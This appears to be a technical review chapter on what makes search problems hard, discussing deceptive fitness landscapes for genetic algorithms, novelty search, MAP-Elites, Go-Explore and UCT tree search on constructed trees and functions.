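For a 1989 dissertation, Reiko Tanese needed a large supply of random test problems with graded difficulty. Each function is a sum of 32 terms on strings of 32 bits. A term depends on a fixed set of positions, for example eight, and adds or subtracts its weight according to whether those positions contain an even or an odd number of ones. Tanese drew the positions and weights at random, then set the signs so that one randomly chosen string receives the full positive weight of every term, which makes it an optimum.

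According to the theory of the time, functions whose terms involve few positions should have been fairly easy. With four positions per term, Tanese's genetic algorithm found the optimum of only 3 of 64 functions, with five runs on each. A hill climber that restarted from a new random string whenever it got stuck solved 23. With eight positions per term, neither method found the optimum, but the hill climber got closer.

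In *What Makes a Problem Hard for a Genetic Algorithm?*, Forrest and Mitchell (1993) repeated the experiment with eight positions per term and then changed one thing at a time. They ran each version once on 20 random functions, with a population of 256 strings for 200 generations.

| Version | Runs that found the optimum | Best score, as a share of the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm, 32 bits | 0 of 20 | 88.1% |
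| The same without crossover | 0 of 20 | 88.4% |
| Each term's positions within a window of 10 bits | 0 of 20 | 92.3% |
| Hill climber, 32 bits | 0 of 20 | 95.4% |
| Genetic algorithm, 128 bits | 19 of 20 | 99.97% |
| The same without crossover | 17 of 20 | 99.85% |
| Hill climber, 128 bits | 20 of 20 | 100% |

Turning off crossover made no difference, because short schemata carry no information on these functions. If any of a term's eight positions is free, half the matching strings have an even number of ones in the eight positions and half have an odd number, so the term averages to zero. A schema that fixes fewer than eight positions therefore has the same average as all its competitors. Crossover has no good short pieces to combine, and the algorithm becomes an inefficient hill climber.

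Crossover easily breaks long schemata, but this had little effect on the score. Packing each term's positions into a narrow window, which shortens the schemata, raised the best score by only four percentage points.

The difficulty depended on how much the terms overlapped. With 32 terms of eight positions each, an average bit in a 32-bit string takes part in eight terms, and flipping it reverses all eight, so a change that repairs one term is likely to spoil others. In a 128-bit string, an average bit takes part in only two terms, so the search can adjust the terms almost independently. The search nearly always solved the 128-bit problem but never the 32-bit one, even though the longer strings have 2^96 times as many candidates.

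In a typical 32-bit run, the population had found its best string, at around 90% of the optimum, and lost most of its variety by about generation 40. Small separate populations also got stuck early, but each in a different place, which explains another of Tanese's odd results: splitting the 256 strings up, even into 64 groups of four, usually gave better scores than keeping them together.

Goldberg suspected that these functions contained some hidden deception after all, but Forrest and Mitchell proved that they can't be fully or consistently deceptive. If a schema fixes any set of positions to the optimum's bits, every term that lies entirely within the set contributes its full positive weight, and every other term averages zero. No competing schema can do better, so a schema containing the optimum is always among the best at every set of positions.

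However, it is only one of the winners. If each term has an even number of positions, flipping all the bits of a string leaves its score unchanged, so every winning schema has at least one equally good rival. Some rivals contain no optimal string. In a five-bit example from the paper, 1111\* ties for the best average at its four positions, but its two matching strings score 0 and 2, while the optimum scores 6. Whitley's definitions assume a single winner and don't settle whether this counts as deception.

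Wilson had proposed calling a problem "GA-easy" if the best schema at every set of positions contains the optimum. On one reading, the Tanese functions are GA-easy, yet genetic algorithms do badly on them. Forrest and Mitchell concluded that such labels should describe how an algorithm performs, and that overlap and missing information deserve as much attention as misleading information. They also questioned the focus on the global optimum, since in many applications a string with 88% of the optimal fitness would be a good result.

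### The Royal Road

Tanese's functions gave crossover nothing useful to combine. The Royal Road functions, by contrast, were designed as landscapes on which a genetic algorithm should do especially well. *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms* (Mitchell, Forrest and Holland, 1992) divides a string of 64 bits into eight blocks of eight. Each block of eight ones adds 8 to the score, and incomplete blocks add nothing. Each designated pair of complete blocks adds another 16, each complete half of the string another 32, and the complete string another 64, for a maximum of 256. According to the building-block hypothesis, crossover should assemble complete blocks into pairs, pairs into halves, and halves into the optimum.

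The first results seemed to favor the genetic algorithm. Over 50 runs with 128 strings each, it found the optimum after 590 generations on average, or 1,022 without crossover. A hill climber never found the optimum in 256,000 evaluations, and its best score was 38% of the maximum.

Then Mitchell and colleagues removed the bonuses for pairs and halves. They expected this to slow the search, but the average fell to 427 generations. The bonuses had worsened an effect now known as hitchhiking. With the bonuses, a string that completes a pair scores 32, while a string with one block scores 8, so copies of the first string take over the population within a few generations. All its other bits spread with it, including zeros in blocks that are still incomplete. Strings that had completed other blocks die out, and the search has to discover those blocks again.

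The genetic algorithm was also slower than one of the three hill climbers it was tested against. In *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?* by Mitchell, Holland and Forrest, the function awards 8 points per complete block and no bonuses. Over 200 runs, the genetic algorithm needed 61,334 evaluations on average. Two hill climbers that move only to better neighbours never found the optimum within 256,000 evaluations. A third, which flips one random bit at a time and keeps the change unless it lowers the score, needed only 6,179.

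The difference comes from how the climbers treat equal scores. About 97% of random strings contain no complete block and score 0, and nearly all their neighbours also score 0. A climber that accepts only higher scores therefore stops almost at once, while one that also accepts equal scores keeps moving across the plateau until it completes a block by chance. It then rejects any flip that would break that block.

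We can calculate how long this should take. Completing one block alone by random flips takes 301 evaluations on average. With eight blocks, most flips fall outside any particular one, and as more blocks are completed, more flips are wasted on them. The expected total is about

301.2 × 8 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/8) = 6,549

which is close to the measured 6,179.

Mitchell and colleagues then asked how fast a genetic algorithm could be if it worked exactly as the hypothesis describes. Their idealized version draws a fresh random string each time, recognizes any complete blocks in it, and instantly crosses them into a saved string. Because every draw tests all eight blocks at once, the factor of 8 disappears, and the expected number of evaluations is about 256 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/8), or roughly 700. The real algorithm needed almost 90 times as many. No practical program can match the ideal, because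 its programmer would have to specify the blocks in advance, but the gap shows how much hitchhiking and related problems slow the real algorithm.

The Royal Road also supports part of the claim about deception, because the function isn't deceptive and comparing averages works on it. Strings with a one at any given position have an average fitness of 0.28, and strings with a zero there average 0.22. By a standard calculation, about 18,000 random strings would be enough to get all 64 bits right nine times out of ten. This is slower than the successful hill climber but more than three times as fast as the genetic algorithm, which struggles even though the problem is easy for a method that uses the averages directly.

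The genetic algorithm did better after changes meant to reduce hitchhiking. Mitchell and colleagues used a 128-bit version with 16 blocks and a population of 500 strings, and they made the reward for each new level very small so that no string could take over quickly. The genetic algorithm and the hill climber took about the same time to complete a first block, but the genetic algorithm was much faster at completing pairs and groups of four, and it reached groups of four about twice as often. Neither completed a group of eight within a million evaluations. The 37 runs were preliminary, and the researchers had adjusted the function and the settings to suit the genetic algorithm.

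Some deception can favor a genetic algorithm over other search methods. Louis and Rawlins, in *Pareto Optimality, GA-easiness and Deception*, defined a class of partially deceptive problems meant to be easy for genetic algorithms with crossover and hard for hill climbers. Wilson explains that such a case can arise when hill climbers that start from different strings get stuck in different places, each with some parts of the string right, and only crossover can combine those parts.

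### Deception with many equal scores

The plateaus that stopped two of the hill climbers are an example of neutrality, where many neighbours score the same. Neutrality removes information from a landscape, which should help the search if that information is misleading.

Beaudoin, Verel and colleagues (2006), in *Deceptiveness and Neutrality*, tested this on strings of 16 bits. They divided the space into networks of connected strings, where all the strings in a network share one score. They measured neutrality as the average number of a string's 16 neighbours that belong to its own network. They then used one of two trap functions to score each network by its distance from the best one. In the deceptive version, scores fall over the first quarter of the distance from the optimum, then rise to 90% of the maximum at the farthest point. In the easy version, scores fall over the first three quarters,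 so they rise towards the optimum across most of the landscape.

The genetic algorithm ran ten times on each of 30 generated landscapes per setting, with 50 strings for 50 generations. When strings had fewer than about five equal neighbours on average, it nearly always failed on the deceptive landscapes and nearly always succeeded on the easy ones. The two success rates converged between five and seven equal neighbours, and above seven both were about 70%.

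Neutrality therefore helped on deceptive landscapes and hurt on easy ones, as expected. Part of the improvement probably comes simply from a larger target, because more strings share the top score as the networks grow. With 2,500 evaluations on a space of only 65,536 strings, even random drawing would likely hit a target of a few dozen strings. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from that of the weaker slope.

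Beaudoin and colleagues also tried to predict these results from the correlation between a string's score and its distance to the optimum. Jones and Forrest, in *Fitness Distance Correlation as a Measure of Problem Difficulty for Genetic Algorithms*, had found that this measure correctly distinguishes easy deceptive problems from hard non-deceptive ones. On Beaudoin and colleagues' most neutral landscapes, the correlation was too weak to be informative, although the algorithm usually succeeded.

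### Learning which bits belong together

Suppose a string of 256 bits contains 64 four-bit traps, and the string's score is the sum of the traps' scores. If we knew which bits belonged to each trap, we could start from any string and try the other 15 settings of each trap, which would take 961 evaluations in total. Without that knowledge, the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm needs about 11.5 billion children on average to escape a single trap.

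A standard genetic algorithm lies between these extremes, and its success depends on where each trap's bits are in the string. If one parent has 1111 in a block, the other has 0000, and one-point crossover cuts through the block, the child gets a mixture that scores worse than either parent's block. The cut splits the block about 1% of the time when its four bits are adjacent, and about 60% of the time when they are scattered at random over the string.

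In *Improving Genetic Algorithms Performance via Deterministic Population Shrinkage*, Laredo, Fernandes and colleagues (2009) used the favorable arrangement, in which the bits of each two-, three- or four-bit trap sit side by side. Their algorithm had no mutation, so every block of ones had to be present in the first population or arise from crossover. For each problem, they searched for the smallest population that found the optimum in at least 49 of 50 runs. They found such a population for the four-bit traps, which shows that a standard algorithm can solve deceptive problems reliably if the population is large enough and the encoding keeps related bits together. Shrinking the population during the run then significantly reduced the number of evaluations on all but the smaller problems.

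People usually don't know which bits are related, so they can't arrange the encoding this way. Linkage learning methods try to detect the related bits during the search. The linkage tree genetic algorithm, which Dirk Thierens introduced, looks for statistical dependence between bits in the better strings of the population. As Huynh and colleagues describe it, the algorithm starts with each bit as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two most closely related clusters until one cluster contains the whole string. For a string of n bits, this gives a tree of 2n − 1 clusters. The algorithm then takes two parents and goes through the tree, swapping their bits in each cluster and keeping the result only if one of the children is better than both parents.

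On concatenated traps, selection soon leaves mostly 0000 and 1111 in each block, because mixtures score poorly. One bit of a block then predicts the other three but not the bits in other blocks. The clusters come to match the blocks, and a swap can replace 0000 with 1111 in one step, wherever the four bits are in the string. The deceptive slope helps here because it removes the mixtures that would weaken the correlation within each block.

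However, some versions save computing time by measuring the relation between clusters only through pairs of bits. This would fail on a Tanese term. Among all strings with an even number of ones in eight given positions, any seven of those positions are independent of one another, so no pair shows any relation. Tanese functions are hard for linkage learning for the same reason that they are hard for crossover.

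In *Scalability of Genetic Programming and Probabilistic Incremental Program Evolution*, Ondas, Pelikan and Sastry measured how two algorithms without linkage learning scale. Both evolve programs represented as trees. Genetic programming swaps branches between programs, while probabilistic incremental program evolution samples each part of the tree independently, using the frequencies in the better programs. On a problem where every correct element adds one point, the number of evaluations grew as a low power of the problem size, for sizes up to 100 elements. When a trap function scored the elements in groups of three, the number of evaluations appeared to grow exponentially for both methods, over sizes from 6 to 33.

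Ondas and colleagues present the second problem as deceptive. But with the parameter value they give, a group scores 0 unless all three elements are right, so the problem is flat. If they ran it with that value, the result indicates that these methods need linkage information even when nothing misleads them. This fits the Royal Road better than it fits the claim about deception.

Other algorithms look for useful groups by evolving them. Correia and Manso (2015), in *A multiset model of multi-species evolution to solve big deceptive problems*, evolve two populations. "Hosts" are complete strings, and "parasites" are short pieces that each have a position and overwrite the host's bits there. The algorithm scores the combined string. An earlier method of this kind worked well only when the user set the length of the parasites close to the length of the traps. In the new version, recombination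 and mutation can lengthen, shorten and split the parasites, so the search adjusts their length itself. Correia and Manso report that the number of iterations needed to find the optimum grows only linearly with the size of the problem, and that results are ten times better than those of earlier methods of this type. A parasite must still occupy consecutive positions, which suits traps whose bits are adjacent.

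### Rewarding new behavior instead of progress

Linkage learning can't help if the whole problem is a single large trap. A more radical approach is to stop rewarding better scores. Frequency fitness assignment favors rare scores instead, and novelty search, an older method, favors unusual behavior.

In 2011, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley published the best-known test of novelty search. The candidates are small neural networks that steer a simulated robot through a maze. The ordinary score measures how close to the goal the robot ends up. This score is deceptive in their hard maze, because some dead ends come very close to the goal while the real route first leads away from it. Robots that drive into one of these dead ends score higher than robots that have covered the first part of the real route.

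Novelty search scores each robot by where it stops, regardless of how close that is to the goal. The score is the average distance from the robot's end point to the 15 nearest end points of other robots, taken from the current population and an archive of earlier robots that were novel in their time. Once many robots have driven into a dead end, stopping there gives a score near zero. The goal is used only to recognize a solution, and the experiment ends when a robot happens to reach it.

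Lehman and Stanley ran each method 40 times on each maze, with up to 250,000 evaluations per run. A third method selected parents at random.

| Method | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Random selection | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

In the hard maze, selecting for closeness to the goal was no better than selecting at random. In the medium maze, novelty search and selecting for closeness both always succeeded, but novelty search was about three times as fast.

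Novelty search differs from random wandering because many different networks produce the same behavior. Most random networks drive the robot into a nearby wall. Once those end points have been recorded, a robot can reach a new one only by getting past that wall, and then past the next one, so the search accumulates driving skill without directly rewarding it. This depends on measuring behavior by the robot's end point, and whoever chooses that measure has already decided that position is what matters in a maze.

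### Keeping an archive of different solutions

Novelty search doesn't try to improve a solution once it has found it. MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, combines the search for variety with ordinary fitness scores. The user chooses a few features of behavior and divides their values into a grid. Each cell stores the best candidate found so far with those features. In every round, the algorithm picks a stored candidate at random, mutates it, and works out which cell the child belongs to. If that cell is empty or contains a worse candidate, the algorithm stores the child there. Candidates compete only with others in the same cell, so a mediocre one can survive if its behavior is unusual.

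On the 20-bit trap, suppose the grid has 21 cells, one for each possible number of ones. The search can get from i ones to i + 1 by picking the cell with i ones, which has a chance of at least 1 in 21, and flipping one of the string's 20 − i zeros and nothing else. Starting from a string with ten ones, the ten steps to the optimum take at most about 3,300 evaluations on average, compared with about a million for random search.

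The search succeeds only because its cells record the count of ones, which happens to lead to the optimum. The scores don't contribute, since all strings in a cell have the same score. If the cells recorded the first four bits instead, the other 16 bits in every cell would drift to zero, and the search would have to flip all 16 at once. The count of ones would also help little if the optimum were a random string with ten ones.

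Go-Explore applies the idea of an archive to sequences of decisions. Adrien Ecoffet, Joost Huizinga and colleagues presented it in 2019 for video games where rewards are rare or misleading. The program groups similar game screens into cells by shrinking each screen to a coarse image with few shades of gray, and it stores a way to reach each cell. It then repeatedly picks a cell, returns there directly, and explores from there with random actions. Ordinary learning programs tend to lose track of promising places they have visited, or fail to get back to them because they try random moves on the way. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player must complete long sequences of moves before earning any points, Go-Explore averaged more than 43,000 points, almost four times the previous best.

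That version returned to a cell by restoring a saved state of the game, which is possible in a simulator but not in the physical world. A second stage then trained a network to reproduce the successful routes when the game included some randomness. A later version can return to a cell by following a learned policy instead. Cong Lu, Shengran Hu and Clune have since replaced the hand-written rules for choosing a cell with a language model.

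### The objection from large behavior spaces

All these methods need far fewer kinds of behavior than candidates. If every 20-bit string counted as its own behavior, the MAP-Elites grid would have about a million cells with one string in each. No two strings would compete for a cell, and the search would do no better than random sampling. The number of cells grows quickly with the number of features. Two features with ten values each give 100 cells, and ten such features give 10 billion.

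Lehman and Stanley showed the problem themselves by removing part of the outer wall of the hard maze. Robots could then leave and stop anywhere in the open space outside, reaching new end points that didn't help solve the maze. Novelty search solved this version in only about one run in 20, hardly more often than search guided by the distance score.

They responded with a later variant in which a robot that fails a minimum requirement can't become a parent, however novel it is. This removes useless regions from the search, but it also removes any route to the goal that passes through candidates that fail. Vassilis Vassiliades and colleagues addressed the growth of the grid by dividing the space of behaviors into a fixed number of regions, however many features there are. This keeps memory use constant, but each region covers a wider range of behaviors as features are added. Candidates that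 behave quite differently then compete on score within the same region, and a misleading score can again eliminate the ones the search needs.

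## Experiments with tree search on constructed trees and functions

The bounds that Orseau and Munos proved for the D-chain describe an extreme case, in which every step towards the largest reward also offers a smaller reward for stopping. Experimenters mostly use milder trees, built so that they know the right move in advance and can change one source of difficulty at a time. UCT handles many of these trees well if its exploration constant suits them. It struggles when a win depends on precise moves far below the root, and in some constructed games its decisions get worse the longer it searches.

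### Random play on rougher grids

James and colleagues used simulated walks on a 10 × 10 grid to test their idea that random play ranks moves correctly on smooth problems. Each action led to other squares with randomly generated probabilities, and a constant M limited how much these probabilities could differ between nearby squares. For every square, they calculated the average result of random play after each action, and checked whether the action with the highest average was also the best under perfect play. This was true for a smaller share of squares as M rose from 0.5 to 1.5. The experiment involved no tree search, so it supports only the claim about random play.

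Replacing random rollouts with better-informed ones can help, but it is risky. James and colleagues generated 10,000 trees with five levels and five moves per position, in which the middle move was always best, and gave UCT only 30 simulations per decision. Rollouts that consistently chose the best move beat random ones, but those that consistently chose a wrong move did worse than random because every sample repeated the same error. In a second tree, with ten levels, rollouts that chose the best move 60% of the time beat random ones at every number of simulations. Real rollout rules are less uniform than these, since a rule that helps in one position may mislead in another.

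### A smooth hill next to jagged peaks

Smoothness is hard to picture in a tree, so James and colleagues also had UCT search for the highest point of a curve between 0 and 1. Coquelin and Munos had used a similar test for BAST, their algorithm for smooth trees. Each move keeps the left or right half of the current interval. After 17 moves the reward is again 0 or 1, and the probability of a 1 is the curve's height at that point. UCT's answer is the point it reaches by following the most visited branches.

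Their first curve, |sin(1/x⁵)|, oscillates faster and faster as x approaches 0 and reaches its maximum of 1 at many points. UCT concentrated on the broad hump near x = 0.9, which is as high as any other. The second curve has the same oscillations at half the size, but its left half sits 0.15 higher than its right half, so the jagged left half reaches 1 while the smooth right half reaches only 0.85. On this curve UCT scored 0.67 on average, less than it would have scored by staying on the smooth hump.

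James and colleagues explain that UCT spends most of its simulations on the hump near 0.9 and moves to the left half too late to collect enough samples there to tell peaks from valleys. This is plausible because the hump near 0.9 is about 0.2 wide, while the widest one in the left half is less than 0.01 wide, so the search has to halve the interval seven times before a branch contains only that hump.

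But this can't fully explain a score of 0.67. A random point on the curve has an average height of 0.76, so UCT did worse than guessing. Random rollouts also favor the correct half at the first move, because the average height is 0.82 in the left half and 0.70 in the right.

Two later experiments on the same curve gave different results. Galván and Valdez Ameneyro (2023), in *An Analysis on the Effects of Evolving the Monte Carlo Tree Search*, measured scores between 0.91 and 0.99 for UCT with 5,000 simulations. Maisto, Gregoretti and colleagues (2021), in *Active Inference Tree Search in Large POMDPs*, found that UCT sampled the whole interval but sampled the hump near 0.9 most often, even when they raised its exploration factor tenfold. UCT therefore does seem to favour the smooth hump, but the figure of 0.67 probably depends on some detail of the original set-up. James and colleagues also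 concluded that a problem needs to be smooth only near its optimum. That fits the first curve, where one of the best points lies on a broad hump, but two curves are little evidence for a general rule.

Galván and Valdez Ameneyro added two curves that they call deceptive. Each has five peaks, which get taller towards the left, from 0.82 to 0.98, while the valleys between them get higher towards the right. On both curves, random rollouts give the right half a higher average, although the tallest peak is in the left half. The left and right halves average 0.43 and 0.55 when the peaks are wide, and 0.20 and 0.42 when they are narrow. The table shows UCT's average score for different values of the constant that multiplies its exploration bonus.

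| Exploration constant | Smooth hill and jagged peaks | Five wide peaks | Five narrow peaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| 1.4 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

On the narrow peaks, more exploration helped throughout. With an exploration constant of 0.5, only 11% of simulations added a new position to the tree, and the rest went back to endings that UCT had already reached. With a constant of 3, 90% of simulations added a new position. But the same increase hurt performance on the curve with the smooth hill, so a large constant doesn't suit every problem.

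Galván and Valdez Ameneyro hoped to avoid this tuning by evolving a new selection rule during each search. Their program started from the UCT formula and produced four mutated formulas per generation for 20 generations, scoring each by its average reward over 30 simulations. The evolved rules did worse than UCT on every curve, whichever of the five constants UCT used. They scored about 0.5 on the narrow peaks and 0.89 on a curve with a single smooth hill, where UCT scored 1. Most evolved formulas kept returning to the same few places, and nearly doubling the number of simulations run after the evolution didn't help. The scoring probably encouraged this, because over 30 simulations a formula that collects decent rewards at once tends to outscore one that explores. They write in the abstract that evolution can "yield benefits in multimodal and deceptive scenarios", but their measured scores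 don't support that.

### Rivals of UCT on the D-chain

In *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Boltzmann Exploration*, Painter, Baioumy and colleagues (2024) ran UCT on a ten-step D-chain. As expected from the theory, UCT chose the first exit, with a reward of 0.9, over the path to the reward of 1. MENTS (maximum entropy tree search), an existing alternative to UCT, soon found the reward of 1. It picks branches at random, favouring those that look valuable, and like SmoothCruiser it adds a bonus for randomness.

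This extra reward can change which move looks best. Painter and colleagues lowered the prize from 1 to 0.5, which made the first exit the right choice. With a weight of 1 on randomness, the value MENTS assigns to continuing along the path approaches 2.74, because the path still offers many choices, while the exit is worth 0.9. MENTS therefore settles on the wrong move however long it runs. A lower weight fixes this, but MENTS then explores too little to find the prize on the original chain.

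Painter and colleagues proposed two algorithms that use randomness only to choose which branches to explore. Boltzmann tree search samples branches much as MENTS does, but gives each position the value of its best move, without MENTS's extra reward for randomness. Decaying entropy tree search adds a bonus for randomness that can shrink as visits accumulate, and ignores the bonus when it chooses the final move. Both provably converge on the best move whatever weight they give to randomness, but how long this takes depends on the problem.

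The ten-step chain is an easy test for any method that explores a lot. Purely random play gets past all the exits once in 1,024 attempts on average, so it would find the prize within 5,000 simulations 99% of the time. Painter and colleagues also tried two grid problems. On a frozen lake with holes and one distant goal, UCT's averages stayed at zero until a simulation happened to reach it. The new algorithms' bonus for randomness steered them away from holes, where no choices remain. On a sailing problem that penalized every step, UCT got useful information from the start, and the new algorithms only matched it.

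Maisto and colleagues tested much longer chains. Their method, active inference tree search, comes from a theory of the brain in which an agent chooses actions that should bring preferred observations and reduce its uncertainty. They ran it and UCT with 5,000 simulations on chains of 10, 100 and 1,000 steps. UCT took early exits even on the shortest chain. The new method reached the end of all three, though its performance declined with length.

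This comparison is less impressive than it looks, because a search that never repeated a finished exit would find the prize on even the longest chain within 1,001 simulations. Maisto and colleagues also used a discount factor of 0.95 per step. If UCT applied this discount to its rewards, the prize on the ten-step chain was worth only about 0.6 at the first exit, so taking the 0.9 was the correct choice.

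Success on the chain also didn't carry over to a harder problem, in which a rover has to collect valuable rocks using an unreliable sensor. On the smaller version, active inference tree search scored 18.6 and a planner based on UCT scored 16.8. On the larger version, active inference tree search scored 15.8 and the UCT planner scored 18.6.

Orseau and colleagues prove, rather than test experimentally, that one version of their rerooted search finds the prize on a chain of depth D in at most (D + 1) × 2^D steps. At depth 20, this limit is 22 million steps, about 20 times the number of leaves.

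### Winning strategies planted in game trees

In *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods*, Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman built game trees in which a player has to find just a few critical moves, whereas on the D-chain every move matters and there is no opponent. If the player gets all the critical moves right, the reward is 1 whatever else either side does. After a critical mistake, the reward is −1, 0 or 1 at random. They counted how many simulations UCT needed for the average reward at the root to reach 0.7 and stay there.

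For trees with 24 levels, two moves per position and critical moves at depths d₁ and d₂, their measurements closely fit

a × C^(d₁/2) + b × 2^(d₁/2) × C^((d₂ − d₁)/2)

where a and b are small constants and C is about 2.37. The first term is the time to find the first critical move, and the second is the time to find the next one. If the second critical move lies ten levels deeper, the second term is 75 times as large.

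The depths appear halved because the opponent moves at every other level. When the player starts to win in one line, the opponent switches to another, so the player needs a winning answer in about 2^(d/2) different positions at depth d. Without an opponent, the player could pick any of the equally good moves between the critical ones and stick with it, so only the number of critical moves would matter, not their depth. On the D-chain, depth hurts UCT because each additional level adds another critical move.

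In a second experiment, the trees had 20 levels and both sides had a planted strategy. Moving left at the root won if the player later found a second critical move. Moving right allowed the opponent to force a win, but the endings off the winning paths were better on that side, averaging 0.5 against 0 on the left. Small samples therefore tended to favor the losing move. Ramanujan and colleagues averaged 100 runs for each combination of depths. Each cell below gives the convergence time when the first samples happened to favor the correct move, followed by the time when they favored the wrong one.

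| Player's second critical move | Opponent's win is shallow | Opponent's win is at mid-depth | Opponent's win is deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 36 / 148 | 77 / 610 | 560 / 3,800 |
| At mid-depth | 950 / 1,000 | 1,500 / 1,900 | 7,900 / 13,000 |
| Deep | 16,000 / 16,000 | 17,000 / 17,000 | 30,000 / 33,000 |

Unlucky first samples slowed UCT most, in relative terms, when the player's own win was easy to find. UCT could otherwise have finished quickly, but it first had to find the refutation of the tempting move. When the player's win was deep, the search took so long anyway that a bad start made little difference.

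A simplified version of UCT shows how this depends on exploration. It picks the branch that looks best most of the time and the other branch a fixed fraction of the time. With a fraction of 10% and one plausible choice of the other parameters, the formulas in the paper give about 34 further visits after a lucky start and about 300 after an unlucky one. With a fraction of 50%, both take about 96. More exploration therefore slows the search when the early results were right and speeds it up when they were wrong.

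### The cost of averaging

UCT is also slow to recover after it has found the right line, because the old results stay in the average. Suppose a position has had m visits with an average reward of v, and from now on every visit earns 1. After k more visits, the average is (k + m × v) / (k + m). Setting this equal to a target t and solving for k gives

k = m × (t − v) / (1 − t)

After 1,000 visits with an average of 0, the search needs 2,333 consecutive wins to raise the average to 0.7, and 9,000 to raise it to 0.9. The longer the search has followed a bad line, the more wins it needs. In the planted trees where both sides had deep wins, the average below the correct move had to reach 0.85 before the average at the root reached 0.7. These convergence times somewhat exaggerate the practical harm, since a program can rank the right move first while the average at the root is still low. But UCT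 uses the same averages to choose branches higher up, so old results also delay its return to a good line.

Instead of averaging, Boltzmann tree search gives each position the value of its best move. A newly found win then counts in full immediately, but so does an error in a move's estimated value. Ramanujan and colleagues call simple rules of this kind "very brittle". When Painter and colleagues applied their algorithms to Go, using a neural network to evaluate positions, averages gave better results because taking the best value spread the network's errors up the tree.

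A power mean is a compromise between the average and the maximum. *Graph-Based Stochastic Power-UCT* (2026) raises each move's average to a power p, weights the results by the moves' shares of the visits, adds them up and takes the p-th root. If 90 visits went to a move with an average of 0.2 and 10 to a move with an average of 0.9, the ordinary average (p = 1) is 0.27. With p = 4, the value is 0.51, and it approaches 0.9 as p grows. A larger p helps the search recover faster from a bad start, but gives a few lucky results more influence.

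### When more search makes decisions worse

In all of these experiments, UCT would get the right answer with enough time. Nguyen and Ramanujan asked whether extra time can make its decisions worse, a phenomenon called lookahead pathology. Researchers had discovered it in the 1980s in minimax search, the traditional method for chess programs. Minimax assumes best play by both sides down to a fixed depth.

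In Nguyen and Ramanujan's games, every position is a win for one side or the other. If the player to move is losing, all moves lose. If the player is winning, one randomly chosen move keeps the win, and each of the others loses it with a probability called the critical rate. At a critical rate of 0, every move from a winning position keeps the win, and at 1, only one does. The same rate applies to both players. The program generates positions only when the search reaches them, so the games can be very large.

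Nguyen and Ramanujan generated 500 games for each combination of settings, most 50 moves deep. They drew each position's evaluation from the scores that the chess engine Stockfish gives to winning and losing positions, to imitate the imperfect evaluations of a real program. They compared how often UCT chose the correct first move after 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 simulations.

At a critical rate of 1, more search led to worse decisions for every exploration constant and number of moves per position tested. At 0.9, this happened mainly when UCT explored a lot and had many moves to choose from. At 0.5, it almost disappeared. The effect at a rate of 1 persisted in games 200 and 2,000 moves deep. When UCT explored heavily, the effect occurred even with perfectly accurate evaluations.

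The cause is that averages over deeper positions depend less and less on the first move. In a game with two moves per position and a critical rate of 1, the player is winning right after the correct first move and losing right after the wrong one, so the shares of winning positions are 100% and 0%. One move deeper they are 100% and 50%, then 50% and 25%, then 75% and 62.5%. The gap halves with every move and is below 0.1 percentage points after ten. In general, each move multiplies the gap by 1 − γ × (1 − 1/b), where γ is the critical rate and b the number of moves per position. With a critical rate of 0.5 and two moves per position, the factor is 0.75, and the gap after ten moves is still 5.6 percentage points.

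A search of ten positions stays close to the root, where the gap is large. In a big search that explores evenly, most positions are far down the tree and dominate the average. Nguyen and Ramanujan proved that UCT behaves this way at a critical rate of 1 if the exploration constant is at least √(N³ / (2 ln N)), where N is the number of simulations. For 10,000 simulations, this minimum is about 230,000, while programmers typically use values around 1. The theorem therefore explains the mechanism, but the evidence for realistic settings comes from the experiments, where the effect appeared at far smaller constants.

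This conflicts with the usual advice to explore more when UCT gets stuck, which Coquelin and Munos gave for the D-chain and which worked on the five narrow peaks. In those problems, UCT fails because it rarely visits the best ending, so exploring more helps. In a game with a high critical rate, both players have very many winning endings below either first move. Finding more of them gives the program little information, since a competent opponent would avoid most of the lines that lead there. Extra exploration adds these irrelevant wins to the average. Nguyen and Ramanujan recommend that users plot the quality of UCT's decisions against the number of simulations before relying on a larger budget.

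It is unclear how often this matters in real games. In 2010, Dana Nau and colleagues concluded that minimax pathology is worst when positions have many moves, when nearby positions have unrelated values (a failure of the smoothness assumption) and when the evaluation distinguishes only a few levels. They found pathology in parts of chess and in variants of the board game Kalah, but it was not widespread. *Learning to Play* (2026) likewise says that it "does not occur frequently". Nguyen and Ramanujan found few signs of pathology in UCT in the random games where researchers first observed it in minimax, though they could test only small trees of that kind.

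### Critical rates in chess

Nguyen and Ramanujan measured critical rates in chess to check whether high rates are realistic. They collected four samples of about 20,000 positions each, taken 10 or 36 half-moves into games played with either random moves or one of Stockfish's three best moves. They used a Stockfish search of 20 half-moves to determine who was winning. The critical rate of a position was the share of the other moves that reversed this result.

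About 40–50% of the positions had a critical rate above 0.9. Later in the game, most positions had rates below 0.1 or above 0.9, so chess seems to alternate between stretches where almost any move will do and stretches where almost every move is a mistake.

These rates probably overstate how unforgiving chess is. The measure excludes draws and depends only on which side Stockfish prefers, so a move from a tiny advantage to a tiny disadvantage counts as turning a win into a loss. In balanced positions, many such moves would still lead to a draw. The measurements also don't show that UCT plays chess worse with more time. Nguyen and Ramanujan leave open whether the pathology occurs in real games.

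### What constructed trees leave out

The difficulty is the same everywhere in the critical-rate games, while in chess a program can leave a dangerous stretch after a few accurate moves. Evaluation errors in the critical-rate games are also independent. A real program that misjudges an attack on the king will probably misjudge it in many neighbouring positions, and averaging can't cancel an error that most of the samples share. In constructed trees, every sequence of moves also usually leads to a separate position, whereas in chess and Go different sequences often reach the same one.

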